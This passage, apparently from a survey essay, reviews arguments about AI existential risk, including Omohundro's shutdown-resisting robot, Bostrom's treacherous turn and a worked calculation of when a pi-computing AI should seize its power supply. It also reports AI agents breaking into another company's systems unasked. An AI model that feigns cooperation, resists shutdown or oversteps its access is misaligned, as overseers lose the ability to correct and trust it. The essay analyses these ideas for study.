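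The psychologist Steven Pinker made a nearly opposite objection, that the case for fearing AI rests on too many assumptions. In a passage that Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker wrote that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and "lay out a chain of abstract reasoning", adding one dubious assumption after another. He thought they ignored evolutionary biology, psychology and the history of technology. Cowen called this harsh but close to his own view. Numbered premises would suit Chalmers, but they would not reassure Pinker and would at most help him say which assumption he rejects.

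### The answers to Chalmers and Cowen

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered Chalmers on May 7, 2023. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, began by disputing the premise of the request. People expect ruin, he wrote, because many lines of evidence have shifted their estimates, and not because of "a crisp deductive argument". He then supplied something close to one anyway, for the sake of discussion. It concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do, and calls such AI "early" if developers build it within five years of the technology's invention. Slightly shortened, it runs:

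1. Such AIs will want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival as an end.
2. They won't value human survival as an end.
3. Developers will make early AIs of this kind capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If there will very likely be no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination before the technology's invention, then, given 1 to 3, early AIs will very likely kill everyone.
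5. There will very likely be no such breakthrough.

Therefore, early AIs of this kind will very likely kill everyone.

Bensinger presented premises 1 to 3 as "strong defaults" that hold unless somebody makes a breakthrough. He acknowledged that a critic could grant all three and still deny that together they are strong enough to support premise 4. For example, if the three defaults and the lack of a breakthrough each have a probability of 90 percent given the ones before, the probability that all four hold is about 66 percent. A reader therefore has to know how strong a "strong default" is before accepting "very likely".

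Bensinger linked to dozens of texts in support of the premises. He acknowledged that his institute, known for predicting ruin, had never written down in one place all its reasons for expecting such AI to be very powerful, or published a central argument that no breakthrough would come in time. He thus conceded a good part of Chalmers's point. He also referred Chalmers to two existing alternatives, Carlsmith's report and an argument by Katja Grace, but there was no agreed standard argument.

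Bensinger had already published a list of ten reasons, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, and his reply to Chalmers drew on it. Two years later he tried again with Soares, Yudkowsky and others in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a general introduction to AI as an extinction threat, built around a handful of stated claims. *The Problem* is closer to what Chalmers had requested, at least as a statement of one institute's view.

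Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, replied to Cowen in a comment that Marginal Revolution reprinted. He agreed that people working on alignment should have clarified their arguments in more formal papers, and he could name only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. His own paper, one of the three Cowen had set aside, was meant to establish misaligned, power-seeking AGI as a credible scientific hypothesis. Ngo thought that most people who found it credible would want to investigate further, whether they put the probability at 10 or 90 percent.

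Cowen repeated his challenge on the podcast EconTalk, this time to Yudkowsky and his online community. According to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, someone opened a prediction market on whether he would accept that anyone had met it by October 2023. One person who took up the challenge built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once they can deceive people faster than people can check them. By that person's account, Cowen thought the simulation was interesting but not evidence. He was right that it isn't evidence, because it assumes that deception will outpace oversight, which is what the two sides dispute.

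A mathematical model is only as good as its premises. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) describes a formula that the writer Rohit Krishnan adapted from the Drake equation, in which astronomers multiply several factors to estimate how many civilizations in the galaxy might be detectable. If a version of the formula had six conditions, all necessary for catastrophe, someone who gave each a 90 percent chance would get 53 percent, while someone who gave each an even chance would get 1.6 percent. Writing out the formula would help them find where they differ, but it wouldn't settle who is right.

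Some parts of the problem also suit equations better than others. Physicists can calculate the yield of a nuclear bomb, but nobody has a formula for whether a particular government will decide to build one, and few people conclude from this that the risk of nuclear war isn't real. Cowen could reasonably demand models of the technical steps, such as how fast AI could improve itself, while accepting ordinary arguments about what companies and governments will do.

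Cowen asked what to infer from the missing papers. That depends on how likely someone was to publish one if the danger was real. Suppose a reader starts with a 30 percent probability that the danger is serious, and thinks that if the alarm was false, there was a 20 percent chance of someone publishing a respectable model by 2023. If the chance was 95 percent under a serious danger, the absence of a model should cut the reader's estimate to under 3 percent. If it was only 40 percent, perhaps because journal editors dislike speculation about machines that don't exist, the estimate should fall only to about 24 percent. Cowen did not say which chance of publication is closer to the truth. Dung's account of academic incentives favors the lower one.

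Careful work can also appear in informal venues. Carlsmith's report was not published in a journal, but Soares wrote a detailed reply, and readers can compare the two point by point. A forum post can attract objections within hours, whereas a journal may take a year to publish one. Forums mostly lack an editor who can make an author answer the best objection before publication, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the author has dealt with it.

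### What was in print before May 2023

The complaint is partly about dates, so it can be checked. By the end of April 2023, before Bensinger's reply and the extinction statement, the following authors had published systematic arguments for all or a substantial part of the case that people could lose control of machines:

- Norbert Wiener, 1960, *Science*
- Vernor Vinge, 1993, proceedings of a NASA-sponsored symposium
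- Bill Joy, 2000, *Wired*
- Stephen Omohundro, 2008, proceedings of a conference on AGI
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008, a collection from Oxford University Press
- David Chalmers, 2010, *Journal of Consciousness Studies*
- Nick Bostrom, 2012, *Minds and Machines*
- Nick Bostrom, 2014, Oxford University Press
- Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, 2017, *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*
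- Stuart Russell, 2019, Viking
- Joseph Carlsmith, 2022, a report for Open Philanthropy
- Ajeya Cotra, 2022, the Alignment Forum
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022, LessWrong
- Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022, *AI Magazine*
- Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, 2022, a preprint

Although the list is incomplete, it shows that systematic arguments existed. A reader who saw the extinction statement in May 2023 and wanted to know why AI might kill everyone could have read several books on the question. The statement didn't mention any of them, so the complaint is still true of the statement itself.

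Chalmers's version of the complaint still holds almost entirely. Fifteen texts with different premises and conclusions are not a canonical source. His own 2010 article covers only part of the case for ruin, the question of whether machines will far surpass people.

Cowen set several conditions, and different works met different ones. Barrett and Baum published a formal model in a refereed journal. It maps routes from self-improving AI to catastrophe using fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace how combinations of failures can lead to an accident. But they offered the model as a foundation for later calculations and did not show that the risk is high. Carlsmith assigned probabilities to his premises but did not publish the work in a journal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's paper went through peer review but lacked the kind of calibration Cowen wanted. So at least one model existed,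 but nobody on the list had met all of his conditions.

Dung's claim that such works were few and mostly outside academic journals is also fairly accurate. Only five of the fifteen appeared in journals, over more than sixty years, and Wiener's and Chalmers's articles don't explain every step that would lead to extinction. The claim would look weaker if university press books counted as academic discussion, as they usually do in philosophy.

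Critics had tested some of these arguments by then. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, July 2020) is a long podcast interview in which Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, examined Bostrom's reasoning. Much of his criticism concerned a specific premise, that powerful AI would arrive suddenly, like a brain in a box, and whether the argument still works if AI improves smoothly instead. As this podcast shows, the best replies to the informal literature were sometimes informal too.

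### The same complaint about the skeptics

Seven philosophers and other researchers made a similar complaint about the skeptics. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed that skeptics mostly make their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that hardly any scholarly publications develop it rigorously. They mentioned a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. They also found that both critics and worried researchers use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

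Their remedy resembles Dung's. They took three popular skeptical arguments and wrote them out with premises and conclusions. The Distraction Argument, which they build from a *Nature* editorial and remarks by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, among other sources, goes roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around future risks, and draws politicians toward laws about future AI.
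2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

Therefore, such talk distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues found the evidence for its first premise weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they saw no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. In any case, extra money could also pay for work on present harms. The executives signed the extinction statement alongside academics, politicians and many others who don't share their interests.

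The Distraction Argument's conclusion is about where attention goes, so even if the argument were sound, it would not show that extinction is unlikely. Lazar and his coauthors avoided this gap in 2023 by arguing directly that the danger was too remote to take priority.

The other two are the Argument from Human Frailty, that the danger comes from flawed people rather than the machines, and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Both become easier to challenge once somebody writes them out. If people used AI to make a virus that killed everyone, humanity would still be extinct, even though people were to blame. And a checkpoint helps only if somebody notices the problem in time and is willing to act. Wiener doubted that people would notice in time, because machines are fast, and Vinge doubted that they would be willing to act,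 because rivals compete.

Two things limit what the paper can establish about skeptics. Swoboda and colleagues did not try to reproduce any particular critic's reasoning exactly, so Gebru could reply that the numbered version of the argument is not hers. Uuk, one of those colleagues, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. His job doesn't affect whether the premises are true, but a skeptic might have written stronger ones.

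An earlier survey was openly partisan. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected dozens of skeptical arguments, many from blogs, interviews and magazine articles, and sorted them by the type of mistake they saw in each. They gave quick answers to some, such as the objection that AI can end humanity only if many separate things all go wrong, so disaster is prevented if any one of them doesn't. They call this incorrect because AI is already harmful and grows more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. But that doesn't answer the objection, because harm today doesn't show that every step toward extinction will happen.

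### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, arguing that debates with an audience vote reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward put-downs. He repeated that most of the doomsday scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. He also gave four arguments of his own, and Alexander (2026) responded to them in order in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

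Pinker's opening argument is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to humans to all-knowing machines. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He said that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of humans. He cited studies of primates and birds which suggest that mental abilities tend to go together, and said that the same is true of AI systems, since the ones that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

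In 2022 Alexander and Pinker had taken part in an online discussion of why language models failed at simple problems, such as counting trophies on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved such problems easily, and by the time of the letters an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That is good evidence against expecting AI to stall at whatever it currently can't do.

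Correlations between abilities are weaker evidence against the other half of Pinker's argument, which is about experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a chemist still has to wait for a slow reaction to finish. How much this delay would protect people depends on how many experiments a takeover would need, which we can't infer from those correlations. Greater intelligence also doesn't by itself give an AI a motive to harm anyone.

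*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a reply published in November, opens with AI 2027, a scenario Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The scenario is a poor target because every added detail makes a story less likely. Alexander could consistently give that exact sequence of events one chance in a thousand while giving extinction by any route the one in five to one in three that Pinker attributes to him. To lower the larger estimate, a critic has to attack something that most of the routes share.

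The letters do contain an objection of that kind. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the exchange in the novelist's voice, Hollis Robbins (2026) says that Pinker regards AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over that power. Almost any account of extinction has to answer this objection, since a machine that killed the people who run its power stations would soon lose its electricity. This dependence protects people only as long as they do that work, so Pinker and Alexander could look at how quickly companies are automating it.

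This exchange is an improvement on the petitions and dismissals of 2023, because each man replied to specific things the other had written, and at least one prediction could by then be checked. But they discussed Pinker's list of objections rather than a statement of the case for extinction that both accepted as the one to refute, and they published in a magazine and a newsletter. Alexander also spent part of his letter saying that he found Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", which a journal editor would probably have cut.

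The day before Pinker's second letter, the philosopher Dan Williams published a more orderly attempt, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He breaks what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterward. He notes that each claim combines a direction with a speed, so a skeptic can accept the direction and dispute the speed. None of the three mentions extinction, so someone who accepts them all still needs a reason to expect it.

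## Arguments made in books, essays and scenarios

To explain why AI would harm people, most of the warnings use an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed between 2006 and 2014. They had little earlier work to build on. In a draft chapter on AI for a collection published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on its catastrophic risks to cite, though he drew on Good and Vinge.

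### A chess robot that resists the off switch

Omohundro presented his part of the argument at a conference in 2008, using a chess-playing robot as his example. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined an intelligent system as one that takes whichever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however people built the system. He derived four tendencies from this:

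- It will improve itself, because a better algorithm helps in every later game.
- It will protect its goal, because if somebody made it care about checkers, it would play less chess.
- It will resist being turned off, because a robot that is off plays no chess.
- It will acquire computers, energy and materials, because these help with almost any goal.

He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

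The argument requires the robot to pursue its goal consistently, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect that. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They will drive in circles, using up fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. An AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. Omohundro thought this process would end with a utility maximizer, a system that scores every possible outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected score.

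Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro's conclusion on the grounds that a chess program searches only among chess moves. Its goal has no meaning outside the game, so it can't discover that stealing computers would help it win. This is true of ordinary chess programs, however powerful the computer, but not of a system whose planning covers the world outside the game, including its own off switch. Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds only for systems that plan this way, which is the kind he had in mind.

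Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned this reasoning into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

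Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence, and his list of useful means is much like Omohundro's, with better technology added.

The orthogonality thesis is easier to defend than it may sound, because it concerns only which minds are possible, not which goals real AI systems will have. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Even the skeptical economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found Yudkowsky's other formulations of the thesis too full of jargon to judge.

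### How calculating pi could lead to a takeover

One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. This goal could give it a motive to take control. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it calculates a trillion digits a year and expects its owners to replace it after ten years. If it cooperates, it will produce ten trillion digits. If it seizes its computers and their power supply, it could run for a million years and produce a million trillion. If it tries and fails, its owners will shut it down at once and it will produce nothing more.

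A system that maximizes the expected number of digits should then try to take control if its chance of success exceeds 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. It doesn't have to hate people to do this. They affect the calculation because they can switch the system off and because they use energy and materials that could go into more computers. The second reason is the classic explanation of why such a system might kill everyone rather than just disarm them.

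Giving the system a smaller goal may not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance it has miscounted, so it can always use more resources to check again. This holds only if checking uses up nothing else the AI values. If its designers gave it even a slight preference for saving effort, it would stop at some point.

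Bostrom's more important qualification is that his strongest conclusions are about an agent without serious rivals. An agent that faces others of similar power may find that there is nothing left to seize, or that trying isn't worth it. He wrote that nobody fully understood how such competition would change an agent's reasons for acting.

### Why good behavior might not be reassuring

The same calculation explains why an AI might cooperate until it is strong enough not to. While the pi system is weak, its chance of taking control may be 1 in a million, so it gets more digits by working quietly for its owners. If it becomes more capable and the chance rises above 1 in 100,000, trying to take control becomes the better choice, though its goal has not changed. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book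 *Superintelligence*.

In the excerpt, self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves well, so they release it. But the test doesn't show that the system is safe, because a system waiting for a chance to pursue different aims would behave as well in the test as one that shared its makers' aims.

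A treacherous turn can happen without any initial plan to deceive. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, the only way to do this is to be helpful and earn money. Later, the AI realizes that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

Good behavior can never refute this argument. But a treacherous turn without any warning also requires the AI to judge its own strength well. A system that thinks its chance of success is 1 percent when it is really zero will try too early and get caught. Among many AI systems of varying skill, some would probably misjudge, so people might see failed attempts before a successful one. They would then have to recognize those attempts for what they were and act on them.

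### How sudden the leap would be

In early versions of the argument, people have no time to learn from failed attempts. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might improve itself extremely fast, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. They added layers of uranium and graphite slowly and steadily, and almost nothing happened until one more layer made the reaction self-sustaining.

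He argued that self-improvement has a similar threshold, with a huge difference between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that leads to 1.0006. In the first case, the chain dies out after about 1,670 improvements in all (1 ÷ 0.0006), while in the second it can keep growing forever.

How fast this would happen depends on how long each round takes as well as on the number of improvements per round. At 1.0006, growth doubles about every 1,155 rounds. That is 19 hours if a round takes a minute, but 22 years if each round requires a week of experiments. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can become infinite within a finite time only if the time for each round quickly shrinks toward zero.

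More recent defenders use economic models instead of analogies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The model then compares the feedback from better AI with the diminishing returns as easier improvements run out. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger, and researchers can try to measure this.

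### From programmed goals to trained ones

The classic examples suggest that a programmer writes in a goal and the machine follows it too literally. Developers today train neural networks rather than writing in goals. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had already discussed how training could go wrong. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize human happiness, for example in faces and voices, and rewarding them for producing it. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence trained this way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, if its network put them in the same category as real smiles. During development the machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, so nobody would notice the fault.

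In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell blamed the danger from AI on what he called the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. If a person reaches for the off switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to do something wrong, so it has a reason to let the person switch it off.

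Russell's version of the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because a capable machine with the wrong objective is dangerous however slowly it was developed. His remedy, making machines uncertain about what humans want, is harder to apply to today's systems. Developers would have to check that training had produced this uncertainty, which runs into the original problem of finding out what training has produced.

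Richard Ngo restated the case for systems of this kind in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He called it the "second species" argument, since humans would become the second most powerful species on Earth. It has four steps:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
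4. The AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo treated agency as a matter of degree, made up of several abilities, such as planning and coherence, that training might or might not produce. His argument also doesn't require a single machine that leaps ahead of the rest. Once a company has trained one capable system, it can run many copies that can share what they learn. These changes make the argument less dramatic but harder to dismiss, since it relies on methods that companies already use. They also make step 3 a question about what training does, which theory alone can't settle.

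### Garfinkel on possible goals and likely ones

For years hardly anyone outside the field examined these arguments closely. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, argued for measured skepticism. A sympathetic reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, said, "We have no good critics." It mentioned LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought the arguments so obviously wrong that they didn't spend time on them. In 2020, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours still described Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays as nearly the whole literature on catastrophic accidents with AI.

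In his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel questioned whether powerful AI would arrive suddenly and whether its likely goals can be inferred from the range of possible ones. Most possible goals might well lead a superintelligence to harm people, he argued, but engineers don't pick goals at random. He gave the example of an airplane's windows, where all but one of the many combinations of open and closed leave at least one window open, yet that is no reason to expect planes to fly with their windows open.

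He also argued that capabilities and goals develop together, so nobody would build a superintelligence first and then choose a goal for it. A household robot that cleans the floor perfectly but throws out the owner's passport isn't good at housework. Its makers would find the fault while the robot was still weak, and would have to fix it to make a product people wanted.

Garfinkel's airplane analogy shows that counting possible goals proves little. But nobody can reliably identify a neural network's goals by inspecting it, the way engineers can check an airplane's windows. The household robot example also works best for faults that show up in training. A machine that had learned to please whoever was watching would pass every inspection, and its fault would appear only when it was unobserved. Defenders of the classic arguments therefore need evidence that training often produces such hidden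 faults. The classic texts couldn't provide it because they were written before these systems existed.

### Grace on what "goal-directed" means

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the whole argument that AI poses an existential risk. She first reduced it to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future away from humans.

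Her most important objection is that "goal-directed" may mean different things in the first step and the second. Companies want systems that get things done, so they will build AI that is goal-directed in some sense. But the second step needs something close to a utility maximizer, which takes every opportunity to advance its goal. The pi system was dangerous because it compared every available plan, including taking over its power supply, but a system can promote an outcome without comparing every plan.

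Grace described a range of systems, starting with a thermostat that turns on the heat when a room gets cold. A cleverer one might also open and close the windows. The far end of the range is a perfect maximizer, which would keep the room at 68 degrees by buying research and building a mining empire. No physical system can reach that end, because the computation would be impossible.

She imagined a household robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for new ways to tidy or make itself more consistent. She doubted that buyers would want much more than this. If maximizers tend to do terrible things, they would also do many smaller unwelcome things, and customers would avoid them. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

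Omohundro's point about circular preferences is the natural reply, since it gives partly consistent systems a reason to become more consistent. Grace accepted that there is some pressure in this direction, but not that it reliably leads to a maximizer. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a conflict about oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular. The pressure might also be too weak to matter for decades.

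Events since 2022 have answered part of Grace's objection. She suggested that if she was right, people would mostly want systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into text or a picture without trying to change the world. Companies have instead worked hard on agents, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers although nobody had asked them to. That took more initiative than following household rules, so it narrows the gap between her two meanings. It doesn't close the gap, because it doesn't show that the agents would take every chance to gain control.

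The pi example also applies to another of Grace's points, that only long-term goals give a reason to take over. Suppose the system values each year's digits half as much as the previous year's. Ten years of cooperation are then worth 1.998 trillion digits to it, and running forever is worth 2 trillion, so it should try a takeover only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure of success. But short-term goals don't give this protection if power brings quick gains. If the takeover let the system calculate a thousand times faster from the first day, a 1 in 1,000 chance of success would be enough to justify trying.

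On the second step, Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace replied that leaving out the nose would also spoil a picture of a face, but AI trained on photographs of faces doesn't leave out noses, and it might learn human values as well as it learns faces. Defenders can answer that an AI may know exactly what people value without caring about it, just as people know that evolution shaped them to have children and use contraception anyway. Grace allowed for a similar possibility, an AI that only pretends to have the intended goals. If training rarely produces such systems, her comparison with faces is a good one.

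She disputed the third step, arguing that people's power doesn't come from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because people share discoveries and build on them. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. One machine somewhat smarter than a person therefore shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. This is a strong objection to scenarios with a single AI, but a weaker one to Ngo's version, in which many copies of an AI pool their knowledge. Grace herself guessed that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

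Grace also rewrote the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do things no individual can, and seek power, but few people expect them to end the world. An obvious objection is that corporations consist of people, who need air and food and can refuse to cooperate. Grace answered that the argument about AI should then include that difference as a premise. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could come to think an existential catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

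### Yudkowsky and Soares's one-try argument

Yudkowsky and Soares do think it overwhelmingly likely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written for the general public, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, but don't understand what the numbers mean. They expect the resulting AI to have preferences that were useful in training but may look very strange outside it. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, though people later invented calorie-free sweeteners.

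The book also argues that a superintelligence with such preferences would have no use for people and would defeat them in a conflict. Engineers usually learn from failure, but nobody would be left to learn from a first failure with a system that can kill everyone. The authors add a story about an AI called Sable to make the defeat easier to imagine.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book goes too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophe. He argued that an AI with somewhat different aims from its makers could still prefer making a deal to fighting. He also thought the comparison with evolution was too weak to support so much of the argument. Unlike evolution, developers can look ahead, test a system in situations designed to bring out bad behavior, examine its internal workings and train it again.

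Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, focused on the claim that people get only one try. If AI improves gradually, developers can practice on systems that are almost as capable as the dangerous ones. She thought the claim therefore depended on a sudden leap in ability, an idea the authors no longer defended at length.

The authors have a reply to Collier that doesn't depend on speed. However gradual the progress, there is a first time that an AI could win if it tried, and until then nobody has tested a system in that position. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show how much the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. Tests on the safe system are good evidence about the dangerous one if the two are nearly identical, but not if the chance to win changes how the AI behaves, as in a treacherous turn. A disagreement about resemblance is a poor basis for the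 certainty in the book's title.

### Losing control without a takeover

All these arguments assume an AI that has goals people don't share. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid that assumption, and argues that humanity could lose control permanently even if AI improves slowly and no system ever tries to seize power.

They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people. People exert control visibly through voting and consumer choice, and less visibly because the systems depend on their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of income has gone to workers for over a century. People have money to spend mostly because somebody needs their labor. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes likewise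 has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these ties weaken. Companies that insist on human decisions lose to those that don't. Governments can fund themselves by taxing AI profits, so they have less reason to listen to voters. People might try to use politics to protect their place in the economy, but the companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and so become even richer.

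Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people live well but no longer decide much, from an absolute one, in which people can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. An absolute loss could end in extinction by the route Moravec had described a quarter of a century earlier.

The weakest step is the one from the relative to the absolute case. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people's share of it fell to 10 percent, they would still have ten times as much income as everyone together has now. They would be in danger only if the price of food and energy rose faster than their income, or if whoever held power stopped respecting their property. The paper gives reasons to fear both but doesn't estimate how likely either is. It makes a better case for disempowerment than for extinction.

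In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes the mechanism in such scenarios, where each loss of human influence causes further losses and nothing pushes back. New technology has often met organized resistance, from the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

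He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so if enough of them believe that machines are about to take over, they may force a change of course long before machines could take over. Jedlička calls this change a "social singularity".

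The Luddites resisted, but they didn't stop the looms. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that strikes work because employers need the strikers, while the paper's argument is about a time when nobody needs human workers. Resistance would therefore have to succeed early, while human work still matters. Jedlička doesn't claim that it would. He accepts that authorities might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that some paths may still lead to disempowerment. His criticism suggests that a smooth loss of power is less likely, but some of the alternatives he describes are violent.

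### What a scenario such as AI 2027 adds

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025. Unlike most of these texts, it specifies who does what and when. A fictional American company automates its own research, each generation of AI helps build the next, and competition with China discourages everyone from slowing down. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds AI that it can oversee, and humanity survives under the control of a small group.

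A scenario of this kind answers the complaint that nobody can describe how a catastrophe would happen. It also makes missing steps in an argument easier to spot. In a story, the claim that competition will override caution has to be shown as a meeting where particular people see a warning sign and decide to continue. Readers who find the meeting implausible know which part of the argument to question. *AI 2027* also reached people who would not have read Bostrom, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look*.

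The scenario can't show how likely its outcome is, and vivid detail can make readers overestimate that likelihood. Its dates allow a partial check. If AI companies automate research on roughly the scenario's schedule, that would support its forecast of capabilities. But the good and bad endings share the same events up to the autumn of 2027, so a match with those events would support both endings equally. The claim that the AI would want to kill people still depends on the arguments about training and goals, which the scenario assumes and can't confirm.

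Such forecasts can also change what they predict. Jedlička thinks scenarios should branch at many points, wherever people might react differently, and he considers the conflict between America and China in *AI 2027* more realistic than a smooth worldwide decline. Kokotajlo and his coauthor Thomas Larsen evidently hope for a reaction. In July 2026 they and four others proposed an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported. The bad ending of *AI 2027* describes what happens when nobody slows down, so it would not be proved wrong if governments agreed to the delay and nobody died.

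## Arguments set out as numbered premises

A critic of Bostrom or Yudkowsky has to work out which steps their conclusions depend on. Several philosophers have done this by reducing the case to a short list of premises, which readers can accept or reject one at a time.

Chalmers did this in 2010 for Good's intelligence explosion. In simplified form, his argument runs:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as humans.
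2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow.
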